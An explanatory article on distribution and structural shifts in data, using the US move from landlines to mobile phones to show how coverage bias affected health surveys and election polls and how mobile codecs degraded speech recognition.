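# Structural shifts in data, such as the move from landlines to mobile phones, and how models handle them

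## The move from landlines to mobile phones and the kinds of data change

Statistical estimates and machine-learning models both depend on data from a data-generating process, which is everything in the world and in the measuring system that determines which data are recorded and with what values. This includes how people behave, how equipment measures their behavior, and which measurements are kept. A structural shift is a lasting change in that process. After such a shift, a model keeps producing answers in the same format and at the same speed, even though the conditions that made those answers good no longer hold.

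The replacement of landlines by mobile phones altered opinion polls, customer records and speech technology. In the United States, a government survey tracked the change for two decades without relying on telephones.

### How American homes gave up the landline

The best figures come from the National Health Interview Survey, which interviews people in person throughout the year. It can therefore count people without a landline, whom a landline survey cannot reach. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the federal agency that runs the survey, calls a home with at least one mobile phone and no landline a wireless-only household. Blumberg and Luke reported in *Wireless Substitution* that 7.8% of adults, about 17 million people, lived in such households in the second half of 2005.

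Most of the table below comes from later releases under the same title: Blumberg and Luke (2015, 2020, 2024) and their release for late 2018. The figures for early 2006 come from a summary by the CDC, the parent agency of NCHS, and those for late 2016 come from an extract that infoDOCKET (2017) reprinted. The row for late 2009 comes from a news item, The Fonecast's *A quarter of US households are mobile-only*, and its date is inferred from the item's comparisons with earlier years.

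| Period | Share of homes that were wireless-only | Share of adults living in wireless-only homes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2005 | 8.4% | 7.8% | Blumberg and Luke |
| Early 2006 | 10.5% | 9.6% | CDC |
| Late 2009 | 24.5% | 22.9% | The Fonecast |
| Late 2014 | 45.4% | – | Blumberg and Luke |
| Late 2016 | 50.8% | – | infoDOCKET |
| Late 2018 | 57.1% | – | Blumberg and Luke |
| Late 2019 | – | 61.3% | Blumberg and Luke |
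| Late 2021 | – | 68.7% | Blumberg and Luke |
| Late 2022 | – | 72.6% | Blumberg and Luke |
| Late 2023 | – | 76.0% | Blumberg and Luke |

The late-2016 figure was the first majority, but it is a share of homes, which is not interchangeable with a share of adults. A count of homes gives a person living alone the same weight as a family of five. Wherever both figures exist, the share of homes is higher, so wireless-only homes must have held fewer adults on average than other homes. NCHS redesigned the questionnaire in January 2019, and releases after that date give shares of adults and children instead of homes. A single chart line joining 50.8% to 76.0% would therefore partly reflect a change in the survey.

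NCHS has since published a release for the second half of 2024, completed in June 2025 (Blumberg and Luke, 2025). *The Landline Decline*, a compilation by the telephone-number company NumberBarn, gives a figure of 78% that may come from that release. It applies the 78% to households in one sentence and to adults in the next. Its count of 208 million people is consistent with adults. But it also puts the share a year earlier at 71%, a level the federal series had already passed by late 2022, so the 78% is no more than plausible for adults.

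The averages combine groups with very different rates. In late 2005, 17.8% of adults aged 18 to 24 lived in wireless-only homes, compared with 1.2% of those aged 65 or over. The share was 19.6% among renters and 3.9% among owners. By late 2023, nine in ten adults aged 30 to 34 had a mobile phone and no landline at home, compared with 54.6% of the oldest group.

The term "landline" has become imprecise. Interviewers for the health survey ask about any working phone inside the home that is not a cell phone, and many such phones now run over a broadband connection. *Voice Telephone Services* (2026), a statistical report from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, lists 15 million traditional switched lines in June 2025, down from 27 million three years earlier. Of those 15 million, 6.4 million served homes, compared with 19.4 million residential internet-based lines. There were 395 million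 mobile subscriptions.

By late 2026, carriers were dismantling the old copper network as well as losing customers on it. *FCC Hits Pause on Verizon's Copper Retirement Plan* (Hearn, 2026) reports that the FCC had let AT&T end copper voice service at more than 184,000 locations in California. *After Extended Review, FCC Approves Verizon Copper Retirement in Nine States* (Neenan, 2026) reports that by 25 November the FCC had lifted its pause on Verizon's plan and allowed the company to begin retiring copper in those states.

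### A vocabulary for shifts

Most predictive models take some inputs, X, and estimate an outcome, Y. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution on which someone built a model and the one the model now meets. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

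The joint probability of inputs X and outcome Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs and P(X|Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. In the common types of shift, one factor in one of these products changes while the other stays fixed.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change in frequency, and P(Y|X) stays the same.
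- **Label shift:** the outcomes change in frequency, and P(X|Y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift**, also called concept drift: P(Y|X) itself changes.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a filter estimates whether an incoming call is a nuisance call using only the caller's type of line. At first, 20% of calls come from mobile phones. Nuisance calls make up 30% of mobile calls and 10% of landline calls, or 14% of calls overall. Some years later, they make up 26% overall. The table shows three different ways this increase could have happened.

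| Invented example | Mobile share of calls | Nuisance share, landline calls | Nuisance share, mobile calls | Nuisance share, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| After covariate shift | 80% | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| After label shift | 23% | 19% | 48% | 26% |
| After concept shift | 20% | 10% | 90% | 26% |

Under covariate shift, people have moved to mobile phones, which changes the mix of calls, but the filter's estimate for each type of line is still right. Under label shift, there are more nuisance callers, but nuisance and wanted callers each use mobile phones and landlines in the same proportions as before, so every estimate the filter makes is now too low. Under concept shift, nuisance callers have adopted mobile numbers in bulk, so the same input now predicts a different outcome. The filter is still right about landlines but badly wrong about mobiles.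 The overall rate of 26% is the same in all three cases, so it cannot be used to identify which shift occurred, and each shift needs a different fix.

The categories overlap a little. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the table shows, but it multiplies the odds of a nuisance call by the same factor, about 2.2 here, for every type of line. This makes label shift easier to correct than concept shift in general, where the relation between X and Y can change differently for each input.

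The changing link between landlines and income is a possible example of concept shift. Suppose a lender or a health agency had used the lack of a landline as a sign of low income. In late 2016, 66% of adults in poverty relied solely on mobile phones, compared with 49% of adults with higher incomes, according to NCHS figures reported by Fortune (2017). By late 2023, Blumberg and Luke put the shares at 80.0% and 75.1%. Over those seven years, people in poverty went from being about 1.35 times as likely as those with higher incomes to lack a landline to about 1.07 times as likely. The database field would still have held a yes or a no, but it would have carried far less information about income.

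In time series analysis, a structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data, rather than random variation. A snowstorm may double the number of landline calls to a clinic for a week, but the average then returns to its old level. If the clinic's patients give up their landlines, the average falls and stays down, and a forecast based on the old average will be too high month after month.

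The distinction can be hard to draw with real data. From late 2021, the share of adults in wireless-only homes rose by 2.0, 1.9, 2.3 and then 1.1 percentage points in successive half-years. Sampling error alone could explain the smaller last increase, since the 95% confidence interval for late 2023 runs from 74.9% to 77.2%. It would take several more half-years of data to tell whether the trend had broken.

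### Selection: who gets into the record

A model's training data contain only the cases that somebody recorded. Their distribution is therefore P(X,Y | recorded), which differs from the distribution in the population by a factor for the chance of entering the record:

P(X,Y | recorded) = P(X,Y) × P(recorded | X,Y) / P(recorded)

A change in P(recorded | X,Y) changes the data even if the population stays the same. A US survey that can reach people only through a landline at home is an example. In late 2005, about 99% of adults aged 65 or over and about 82% of those aged 18 to 24 lived outside wireless-only homes (both figures include the few people with no phone), so an older adult was roughly 1.2 times as likely as a young one to be reachable. In late 2023, 44% of the older group and 16% of the younger had a landline at home, which raised the ratio to about 2.7. With the same dialling procedure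 and no change in the population's ages, the survey would have collected a much older sample in 2023.

How much this matters depends on what determines whether a person is recorded. If that depends only on the inputs X, P(Y|X) is the same among recorded people as among everyone, and the result is a covariate shift. This would be the case if having a landline depended on age, but people of the same age with and without landlines were otherwise alike.

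Blumberg and Luke note that in survey data from 2003 to 2018, adults in wireless-only homes were more likely to smoke and less likely to have health insurance than adults in homes with landlines, and age is unlikely to account for all of that. Suppose that in a hypothetical age group 20% of people smoke and everyone at first has a landline, so a landline survey finds a smoking rate of 20%. Later, only 30% of the smokers still have a landline, compared with 60% of the non-smokers. Of every 100 people, the survey can now reach 6 smokers and 48 non-smokers, so it finds a smoking rate of 11%. Smoking appears to have fallen by almost half, although nobody quit. This shows up in the recorded data as a change in P(Y|X), which cannot be distinguished from a real change in habits using those data alone. Survey researchers call the resulting error coverage bias.

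### Three routes into the data

The telephone change reached data by three routes, and they produce different kinds of shift.

**Who is reached.** The move to mobiles affected survey data through selection, by changing which people surveys could reach. A telephone survey draws its contacts from a set of numbers, called the sampling frame. In 2005 most major American survey organisations, including NCHS, left mobile numbers out of their random-digit-dial surveys, in which interviewers call randomly generated numbers. Homes that gave up their landlines were therefore no longer in the frame. Even people with landlines could be missed. In late 2023 another 14.0% of adults had a landline at home but took all or almost all of their calls on a mobile.

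The move from landlines to mobile phones changed what a telephone number field means. A landline number belonged to a household at a fixed address, while a mobile number usually belongs to one person, who may take it to another city. A column headed "telephone" can hold ten digits in both cases and pass every format check, even though the number no longer relates to a place or a family in the same way. This is concept shift for any model that infers location or household from the number.

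Mobile networks pass speech through a codec, which compresses it for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end, and the rebuilt speech sounds different from speech on an old copper line. If a listener can still hear the words clearly, the relation between words and sound has barely changed, so this is closest to a covariate shift, though the new sounds may have been rare or absent in the training data. The signal could also change for callers without a mobile phone, because households that kept a "landline" had often left the old network. By the regulator's count for June 2025, three-quarters of the remaining residential wireline connections were internet-based.

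### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Shifts also differ in timing. A sudden change happens on a particular date, as when a carrier switches off the copper lines serving a street or a survey agency introduces a new questionnaire. A recurring change comes and goes, as when calls on office lines drop every weekend and pick up again on Monday, and a model with data from both states can usually allow for it. In a gradual change, the old and new conditions coexist for years in shifting proportions.

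The move to mobile phones was gradual and appears permanent. It was abrupt for a single household, since a line is either connected or not, but millions of households disconnected at different times, so the total number of landlines fell smoothly. In NumberBarn's survey of 1,006 adults in January 2026, 27% missed having a landline at home. However, line counts show no sign of a return, and carriers are removing the network that many of those people would need.

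Between late 2005 and late 2023, the share of adults in wireless-only homes grew by 68 percentage points, or about a third of a point a month. The health survey's estimate for late 2023, based on interviews covering 14,113 adults, has a margin of error of about one point in either direction. Even a survey of that size, repeated every month, could not have reliably detected the change from one month to the next.

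## Telephone surveys and the people without landlines

When nearly every American home had a landline, surveys that called only landlines missed few people. As households gave up their landlines, the results represented a shrinking share of the population.

### Random-digit dialling

In random-digit dialling, a computer generates the last few digits of each telephone number at random, so the sample includes people with unlisted numbers. Most numbers generated this way belong to businesses or are unassigned. To waste fewer calls, survey firms divided American numbers into banks of 100 that shared the first eight of their ten digits, and dialled only in banks with at least one listed home number. That left out 3% to 4% of households, and about another 2% had no telephone. Researchers could accept gaps of that size for most purposes.

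The landline frame also left out the exchanges that phone companies used for mobiles, and pollsters had practical reasons not to add them. HuffPost's *Pew: Growing Cell Phone Poll Bias Favors Republicans* (2010) explained that mobile interviews cost more and that federal law required a person to dial each mobile number by hand, which ruled out automated polls. In October 2010, when a quarter of homes had mobile phones but no landline, Pew Research Center noted that virtually all automated polls still left mobiles out.

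Statisticians also weight landline and mobile respondents differently. In a home with three adults and one landline, the interviewer picks one adult at random, so each is a third as likely to be interviewed as someone who lives alone. Statisticians therefore multiply the chosen adult's weight by three. If the home has two landlines, it is twice as likely to get a call, so they halve the weight. A mobile phone usually has one user, and the interviewer surveys whoever answers.

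### The formula for coverage bias

Let m be the share of the population outside the frame, C the average answer among people inside it, and M the average among people outside it. The average for the whole population is (1 − m)C + mM. A survey that reaches only people inside the frame estimates C, so its error is

C − [(1 − m)C + mM] = m(C − M)

Coverage bias is therefore the share of the population missed multiplied by the difference between the people covered and the people missed. If either is zero, there is no bias.

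In a hypothetical poll, 48% of people with landlines support a proposal, compared with 58% of people without landlines. If both figures stay the same while the share of people without landlines grows, support in the whole population rises.

| Invented example: share without a landline | Support in the landline poll | Support in the whole population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 49% | −1 point |
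| 30% | 48% | 51% | −3 points |
| 50% | 48% | 53% | −5 points |

The poll's result stays at 48% throughout, even after the proposal has gained a majority. Interviewing more people would not correct this. The usual margin of error falls from about 3 points with 1,000 interviews to about 1 point with 10,000, but it measures only random sampling error within the frame. The larger poll would give a more precise estimate of support among people with landlines, not among the whole population.

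Pollsters usually weight their data, so that each age group, for example, counts in proportion to its share of the population. This removes the error that comes from having too many older people in the sample, but it cannot change the answers within an age group. If group g makes up a share W of the population, the bias that remains is the sum over all groups of

W(g) × m(g) × [C(g) − M(g)]

Under covariate shift, people of the same age answer alike on average whichever phone they have, so weighting by age removes the bias. Otherwise some bias remains, and its size can't be estimated from the landline data alone. Researchers could get the share of people missed from the National Health Interview Survey, but they had to interview those people to learn how they differed.

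### Measured bias in health surveys

In 2007 Stephen Blumberg of the National Center for Health Statistics said researchers were seeing "for the first time some bias that is meaningful", American Medical News reported. Landline surveys risked underestimating smoking, binge drinking and HIV testing, and perhaps overestimating obesity.

The best state-level measurements come from 2008, when the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a very large telephone survey that state health departments run with the CDC, tried mobile interviews in 18 states. In *Improving Public Health Surveillance Using a Dual-Frame Survey*, Hu, Balluz and colleagues (2011) compared 16 health measures across 165,672 landline interviews and 5,361 interviews with adults who had only a mobile phone. The table shows seven of these measures, and its last column is the landline figure minus the combined landline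 and mobile figure.

| Health measure, 18 states, 2008 | Landline | Mobile only | Combined | Error of landline figure, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binge drinking | 14.8% | 28.6% | 17.0% | −2.2 |
| Current smoking | 18.7% | 30.8% | 20.6% | −1.9 |
| Went without care because of cost | 13.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | −1.2 |
| Any health coverage | 86.2% | 70.4% | 83.7% | +2.5 |
| Flu shot in past year | 37.5% | 22.4% | 35.1% | +2.4 |
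| Obesity | 26.7% | 24.5% | 26.4% | +0.3 |
| Asthma, ever | 14.0% | 15.6% | 14.3% | −0.3 |

The formula gives these errors if about 16% of adults had only a mobile phone. For smoking, 0.16 × (18.7 − 30.8) is −1.9. This match doesn't independently confirm the formula, because the researchers weighted the combined sample to an estimate of that same share. Because the missed group was small, a 12-point difference between the two groups produced only a 2-point error. But in relative terms, the landline figures understated smoking by about a tenth and binge drinking by about 15%.

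Hu and colleagues then tested whether the differences arose only because mobile-only adults were younger (64% were under 35, compared with 25% of landline respondents). After they adjusted for age, sex, education, marital status and employment, the differences in asthma and obesity disappeared, so ordinary weighting could plausibly have corrected a landline survey for those measures. Differences remained for nine of the 16 measures. The odds of smoking were still 45% higher among mobile-only adults than among landline respondents with the same characteristics. However, people may answer differently on a mobile phone, perhaps in a shop or with friends listening, and this design could not separate that effect from a real difference between the groups.

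The National Health Interview Survey avoids that complication because its interviewers question everyone in person. Blumberg and Luke (2009), in *Reevaluating the need for concern regarding noncoverage bias in landline surveys*, used its 2007 data to compare adults who had landlines with all adults. After they weighted the landline group to match the full population, the bias was generally below 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.1 to 2.4. It was larger among young adults and adults with low incomes, from 1.7 to 5.9 points, for measures such as smoking, binge drinking and health insurance. They concluded that landline surveys might still be adequate for measuring the health of all adults, but called for caution with these groups.

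The formula helps to explain the pattern, since landline surveys missed a larger share of these groups. In early 2011, Blumberg and Luke found that 58.1% of adults aged 25 to 29 lived in wireless-only homes, compared with 7.9% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 46.8% among adults in poverty and 27.7% among adults with higher incomes. A small average bias could therefore hide a serious bias in the groups that many health programmes try to help.

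### Measured bias in opinion polls

Political polls showed the same pattern. In 2009 and 2010 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran 11 surveys that called both landlines and mobiles. In *Assessing the Cell Phone Challenge to Survey Research in 2010*, Christian, Keeter and colleagues (2010) compared the landline results with the combined results on 72 questions from these surveys, weighting both to the same population figures. The results differed by 2 percentage points or less on 43 questions and by at least 3 points on the other 29. The largest gap was 7 points, for owning a desktop computer.

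In 2006, adding wireless-only adults to the landline sample changed the results by an average of 0.7 points across 46 comparisons. By 2010, it changed them by an average of 1.6 points. The proportion of wireless-only adults had about doubled by then, so the formula would predict roughly this increase even if the difference between the two groups had not grown.

The landline poll gave a higher estimate of internet use than the combined poll, 76% compared with 74%, even though it excluded wireless-only adults, who tended to be young. Among wireless-only respondents, 41% were under 30, compared with 7% of landline respondents, and younger people were more likely to use the internet. But 43% of wireless-only respondents had household incomes below $30,000, compared with 26% of the landline sample, and people with low incomes were less likely to use the internet at that time. Age and income had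 opposite effects on the estimate, so the bias could be small on this question and larger on others.

A bias of a few points can change which party appears to be ahead in an election. In spring 2010, Christian and colleagues found the two parties tied at 44% for that year's congressional elections in their combined landline and mobile sample, but Republicans led 47% to 41% in the landline sample alone.

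That autumn the Pew Research Center measured the effect again in three polls with 5,216 likely voters. Its report *Republican Vote Share Bigger in Landline-Only Surveys* (2010) put the Republican lead at 12.7 points among landline respondents and 7.6 points in the combined sample, a difference of 5.1 points. The difference had been 2.4 points in the autumn of 2008. Pew's last poll before the 2010 election had Republicans ahead by 12 points among landline respondents and by 6 points overall. When Pew did the analysis, they led by about 7 points in the incomplete national count.

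The bias doubled, but the share of adults living in wireless-only homes grew by only about half, from about one in six in early 2008 to one in four in early 2010. Landline ownership alone therefore does not explain the change. Either the voting preferences of people with and without landlines had also moved apart, or chance exaggerated the increase in bias, and three polls are too few to tell which.

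Among registered voters, nearly all the bias came from people under 50.

| Age, registered voters, autumn 2010 | Lead in combined sample | Lead in landline sample | Shift towards Republicans, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | Democrats +15 | Democrats +4 | 11 |
| 30–39 | Democrats +16 | Democrats +11 | 5 |
| 40–49 | Republicans +9 | Republicans +14 | 5 |
| 50–64 | Republicans +1 | Republicans +2 | 1 |
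| 65 and over | Republicans +7 | Republicans +8 | 1 |

The comparisons are within age groups, so weighting by age could not have removed these shifts. A pollster who gave more weight to the few young people on landlines would have given more weight to a group that was unusually Republican for its age. The 11-point figure is rough because the landline sample had only 430 registered voters under 30, so the lead measured among them has a margin of error of about 9 points even before accounting for weighting.

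Pew also found a bias that the simple formula leaves out. Many people had both kinds of phone, so the landline frame included them, but those who answered their landline differed from those who answered their mobile. Among likely voters with both, Republicans led by 12 points in landline interviews and by 5 points in mobile interviews. Adding just the wireless-only voters to the landline sample reduced the Republican lead from 12.7 to 9.5 points, while adding everyone interviewed by mobile reduced it to 7.6. So nearly two-fifths of the reduction came from people whom a landline survey could have reached but often did not.

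### How the largest health survey changed its method

Surveys could reach these people by calling mobiles as well, but adding mobiles to a long-running survey also creates a break in its data. The BRFSS had used landlines since 1984, and by 2010 it was completing 430,000 interviews a year. States and the federal government use its results to follow trends in smoking, obesity and other risks, so they could mistake the effect of a new method for a change in people's health.

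CDC's *Methodologic Changes in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System in 2011* (2012) describes how the agency added wireless-only adults to the survey. In 2004 a panel of survey experts advised CDC to account for wireless-only homes and improve its weighting. CDC began testing both changes in 2006 and paid for the 18-state pilot in 2008. By 2010, 48 states were routinely interviewing wireless-only adults, but CDC left those interviews out of the public results. It first included them in the 2011 data, which it released in 2012.

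By early 2011, 30.2% of adults lived in wireless-only homes. Blumberg and Luke reported that 31.6% of households were wireless-only and that 36.4% of children lived in such homes. CDC's note mistakenly gives their 36.4% as the share of households.

Cost was one reason for the slow start. The pilot's planners assumed that a mobile-only interview cost about five times as much as a landline one, mainly because interviewers had to call many mobile users who turned out to have a landline too. If p is the share of adults who have only a mobile, and k is the cost of a mobile-only interview divided by that of a landline interview, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from giving mobile-only adults this share of the interviews:

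p / [p + (1 − p)√k]

With p at 20% and k at 5, mobile-only adults make up 10% of the sample, half their share of the population. Weighting then corrects for this. They were also harder to persuade to take part. The response rate was 31% in the mobile sample and 49% in the landline sample. About 3% of those interviewed had a number from a state where they no longer lived, so the interviewers passed their answers on to their current state.

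The second change was to the weights. Under the old method, poststratification, CDC sorted respondents into cells by characteristics such as age, sex and race, and scaled each cell to its known size in the population. This requires a population count for every cell, and nobody had such counts by type of phone. The new method, raking, requires only the total for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match each total in turn, and repeats this until they match all the totals. CDC could therefore add education, marital status, home ownership and type of phone to the weighting.

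Before the switch, CDC gave each state three versions of its recent results: landline interviews with the old weights, landline interviews with the new weights, and landline and mobile interviews together with the new weights. The difference between the first two is the effect of the new weights, and between the last two, the effect of adding mobile interviews. The new weights alone raised smoking estimates for 2007 to 2010 by 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points, and adding mobile interviews raised the 2009 and 2010 estimates slightly further. These figures combine the participating states and territories, and CDC warned against reading them as national estimates.

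Most of the jump appeared before CDC had added any mobile users, so their earlier absence explains only part of it. The old landline results had probably also given too little weight to groups who smoke more, such as people with less education, even though some of them had landlines and had answered. Leaving out mobile users and underweighting these groups had each made smoking look rarer than it was.

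The new weights and the mobile interviews sometimes moved estimates in opposite directions. Utah IBIS's *Understanding the Impact of Changes in BRFSS Weighting Protocols* has tables for one unnamed state. The share of adults who had exercised in the past month was 69.0% under the old method. It fell to 66.0% with the new weights and returned to 69.0% with mobile interviews, leaving no net change. On a question about how often people smoked, which seems to have gone only to those with a history of smoking, the share who still smoked rose from 49.7% to 55.4% with the new weights, then fell to 52.3% with mobile interviews. Mobile interviews did not lower the estimate in the combined data.

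CDC told users that they could not accurately compare the new figures with earlier ones point by point. Health officials had feared that politicians would read a rise in smoking between 2010 and 2011 as a failure of public health programmes and cut the programmes' funding. The slope of the smoking trend was about the same under the old and new weights, so users could still usefully compare years before the break with each other, or years after it with each other, but it was a mistake to draw a single trend line across the break.

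Researchers who needed a long series had to make the older and newer data comparable themselves. *Cigarette smoking prevalence in US counties*, a study of the years 1996 to 2012, describes a first correction for race, marital status and education, which are related both to smoking and to owning a landline. The estimates from the 2011 sample still came out above those from 2010, which the researchers considered an unlikely departure from the recent trend, so they added a second correction. The remaining gap fits the finding from the 18-state pilot that mobile-only adults smoked more than otherwise similar people.

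CDC kept increasing the mobile share after the switch. It expected about 11% of interviews in a typical state to be done by mobile in 2011, and about 20% in 2012. By 2016, every state had to complete at least 35% of its interviews by mobile, and some reached 65% (Iachan, Pierannunzi and colleagues, 2016, *National weighting of data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS)*). The survey now also included mobile users who had a landline at home, so it could reach people who rarely answered their landline.

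### Gallup and the 2012 election

Gallup's error in the 2012 presidential election, one of the best-known polling failures of the period, also raised suspicions about landlines. Gallup had Mitt Romney leading Barack Obama by 7 points in mid-October and by 49% to 48% in its final poll. Obama won by 3.85 points, so the final poll's margin was wrong by almost 5 points.

Gallup reached half its sample by mobile phone and half by landline. In April 2011, it stopped dialling landline numbers at random and began drawing them from directory listings. This excluded people with unlisted landlines from the landline half, although Gallup could still reach those who also had a mobile. Gallup later commissioned a review led by Michael Traugott, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, and published the findings in June 2013.

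The coverage bias formula gives a rough estimate of how much the listings could have mattered. The New Republic's *The Fix Is In* (2013) cites research by the polling group Democracy Corps on likely voters whom a pollster could reach by random dialling but not from lists. They made up 2% of likely voters and favoured Obama by 58% to 36%, a lead of 22 points. If everyone else favoured Obama by about 4 points, leaving these voters out would lower his lead by 0.02 × (22 − 4), or roughly 0.4 points. Gallup's weighting by race and ethnicity, which this estimate leaves out, would have made up for part of that loss.

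Gallup also tested the change directly in 2013 by running listed and random-digit landline samples side by side. After weighting, their results barely differed. An experiment after the election cannot recreate the campaign, but it supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic.

The review named three other likely causes. The first was the questions Gallup used to identify likely voters, which relied heavily on past voting and interest in the campaign and so favoured older, settled and white voters. Gallup had Obama ahead by 3 points among registered voters, so selecting likely voters moved the margin 4 points against him. The shift in other polls was about 3 points, so Gallup's method may have reduced his margin by one extra point.

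Gallup had also interviewed too many people in some time zones. It weighted each broad region correctly, but within the West, for example, it had too many people from the Mountain zone and too few from the more Democratic Pacific zone. The review estimated that tighter control of time zones would have added at least one point to Obama's margin in the final sample. The last suspected problem was a series of yes-or-no questions about race, which had contributed to a sample with too few minority voters.

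Frank Newport, Gallup's editor-in-chief, said that "none of these factors are large, in and of themselves", according to HuffPost. But a summary by the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan called the sampling design the main problem, because people with listed landlines tend to be conservative. That tendency may well be real, but if weighting made the two kinds of landline sample agree in the 2013 side-by-side experiment, the listings probably accounted for little of a 5-point miss in 2012.

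Gallup went back to random-digit dialling anyway, and changed its race questions and its control of time zones. It left its likely-voter questions for further tests, which was reasonable because nearly all polls of likely voters had underestimated Obama that year, and it was unclear whether the selection of likely voters or the underlying samples had caused the error.

### How polls reach people in 2025 and 2026

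Major American polls no longer share a standard sampling frame. The New York Times and Siena still poll by telephone, but they take their numbers from voter records and conduct nearly all their interviews on mobile phones. The Pew Research Center has moved most of its work to a standing panel, which it recruits by writing to a random sample of home addresses. Most members answer online, and a smaller number answer by telephone. Other firms, such as YouGov, mainly survey online panels of volunteers who are not recruited at random, so their results depend heavily on weighting.

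Sampling by address does not depend on which phones people own, but a survey answered online still misses people who do not use the internet. Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, estimated the effect of limiting the BRFSS to internet users. They found bias in its figures for general health, smoking and binge drinking. The size of the bias varied by measure, as it had when surveys missed people without landlines. Some pollsters offer a telephone or paper alternative partly for this reason.

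## Speech and speaker recognition on mobile calls

When pollsters added mobile numbers to their surveys, they reached people they had been missing, but mobile calls sounded different from landline calls. Human interviewers could usually cope with the difference. Speech recognition software turns speech into words, and speaker recognition software checks who is talking. Both often made more mistakes on mobile calls if engineers had built them from landline recordings.

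### From the caller's mouth to the recogniser

If someone in 1999 said the same sentence into a landline phone and an early digital mobile phone, the signals would already differ at the microphone. A landline handset keeps the microphone close to the mouth, usually in a fairly quiet room. A driver using a mobile phone with a hands-free kit sits further from the microphone, which picks up less voice and more engine noise.

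Landline and mobile networks both remove the highest and lowest frequencies of speech. An ordinary narrowband call carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, *TeleASR-Amharic*, 2026). The network samples the signal 8,000 times a second, so it can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz. Much of the energy in an "s" or an "f" lies above that, so callers often have to spell out names. But landline calls lack those frequencies too, so the narrow band explains little of the trouble that a recogniser trained on them had with early mobile calls.

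The codec matters more. A digital landline uses a codec called G.711, which stores each sample as an 8-bit number. That takes 64 kilobits per second (kbit/s) and follows the original sound wave closely. Early mobile networks did not have enough radio capacity to give each call that much, and some of their codecs used less than a tenth of it. Such a codec analyses a short stretch of speech and sends a compact description of it, made up of the settings for a filter that imitates the mouth and throat and a signal to drive the filter, which imitates the buzz of the vocal cords or the hiss of breath. The receiving phone uses the description to build new speech. *Q-BWE* (2026), which tests software for restoring missing frequencies, found that G.711 did fairly little harm, while AMR-NB, a narrowband mobile codec, caused most of the loss of quality.

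Radio interference can also destroy pieces of the encoded speech. The receiver then has to fill each gap, often 20 milliseconds long, with silence or by repeating the last good piece. In tests with 3% and 5% of the pieces missing, *Q-BWE* found that repetition better preserved the quality a listener would notice, but silence could keep the signal closer to the original waveform. The better method for listeners may therefore not be the better one for a recognition model.

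At the receiving end of the call, the recogniser converts the sound into features, the numbers it uses as input. A typical recogniser of the period took a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and measured the energy in a series of frequency bands. It took the logarithms of those energies and converted them into about a dozen numbers, called cepstral coefficients, that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. It also calculated how fast these coefficients were changing and used the results as features. Because the windows overlap, one 20-millisecond gap affects four or five windows in a row.

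The recogniser compares these features with the ones it learned for each speech sound. The caller has said the same words on both phones, but the microphone, noise, codec and gaps have all altered the features, so the shift is close to a pure covariate shift.

### Why a standard correction failed

Landline recognisers already had a way to deal with differences between telephone lines. Suppose a line weakens some frequencies by the same amount throughout a call. If X(f,t) is the strength of the speech at frequency f and time t, and H(f) is the effect of the line, the recogniser receives

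Y(f,t) = H(f) × X(f,t)

and therefore

log Y(f,t) = log H(f) + log X(f,t)

The line adds a constant amount to the logarithm of the signal's energy at each frequency. Each cepstral coefficient is a weighted sum of these logarithms, so the line adds a constant to it too. Subtracting each coefficient's average over the call removes the constant. Engineers call this cepstral mean normalisation.

Background noise breaks the method because it adds to the sound's energy instead of multiplying it. For example, noise with an energy of 10 would raise a loud sound from 1,000 to 1,010, which hardly changes its logarithm, but it would double a quiet sound from 10 to 20, so no single constant can correct both. A low-rate codec causes a similar problem because its distortion depends on the sound and changes from moment to moment.

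In *Rapid CODEC Adaptation for Cellular Phone Speech Recognition*, Naito, Kuroiwa and colleagues (2001) measured the loss of accuracy on Japanese networks. They trained a recogniser on nearly 120,000 utterances from 2,414 landline callers. Thirty people then each spoke ten company names over each network, and the recogniser had to pick each name from a vocabulary of 3,000.

| Network | Codec rate, kbit/s | Word error, landline model | Word error, model adapted to the network |
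|---|---|---|---|
| Landline | 64 | 2.7% | – |
| PHS (mobile) | 64 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| CDMA (mobile) | 1.2–9.6 | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Digital cellular (mobile) | 5.6 or 11.2 | 7.9% | 5.3% |

The landline model worked as well on PHS, a Japanese mobile system that used the same codec as the landline network, as it did on landline speech. So going wireless did not by itself raise the error, and the codec is the most likely cause of the extra mistakes on the other two networks. With about 300 words per network, the landline model made roughly 8 mistakes on landline speech and 21 on CDMA speech. A difference of half a percentage point is only one or two words.

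The networks may have differed in other ways, such as how often they lost data. Naito and colleagues collected their training speech in quiet places such as homes and offices, so the experiment also provides little evidence about noise. They expected callers in crowds, vehicles and railway stations to be a further problem.

### Compensation, adaptation and mixed training

One way engineers tried to close the gap was compensation, which changes the incoming features to look more like landline speech and leaves the recogniser alone. Sonmez, Rajasekaran and Baras applied it to speech from hands-free mobile phones in *Robust Recognition of Cellular Telephone Speech by Adaptive Vector Quantization* (1996). Their method uses a codebook, a list of typical feature values, and adjusts it to fit mobile speech as the speech arrives. The difference between an old entry and its adjusted version shows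 how the mobile call has shifted that type of sound, so the system can correct for the shift.

The adjusted codebook entries have to stay matched to the right sounds. Recording the same speech on both kinds of phone at once can ensure this, but it is expensive. Sonmez and colleagues instead made the adjusted codebook keep the arrangement of the original.

Compensation cut the word error rate of landline-trained models on spoken digits from 23.8% to 13.6%, which would still have been too high for dialling by voice. If errors were independent, the models would get only about 23% of ten-digit phone numbers completely right, compared with 7% before compensation.

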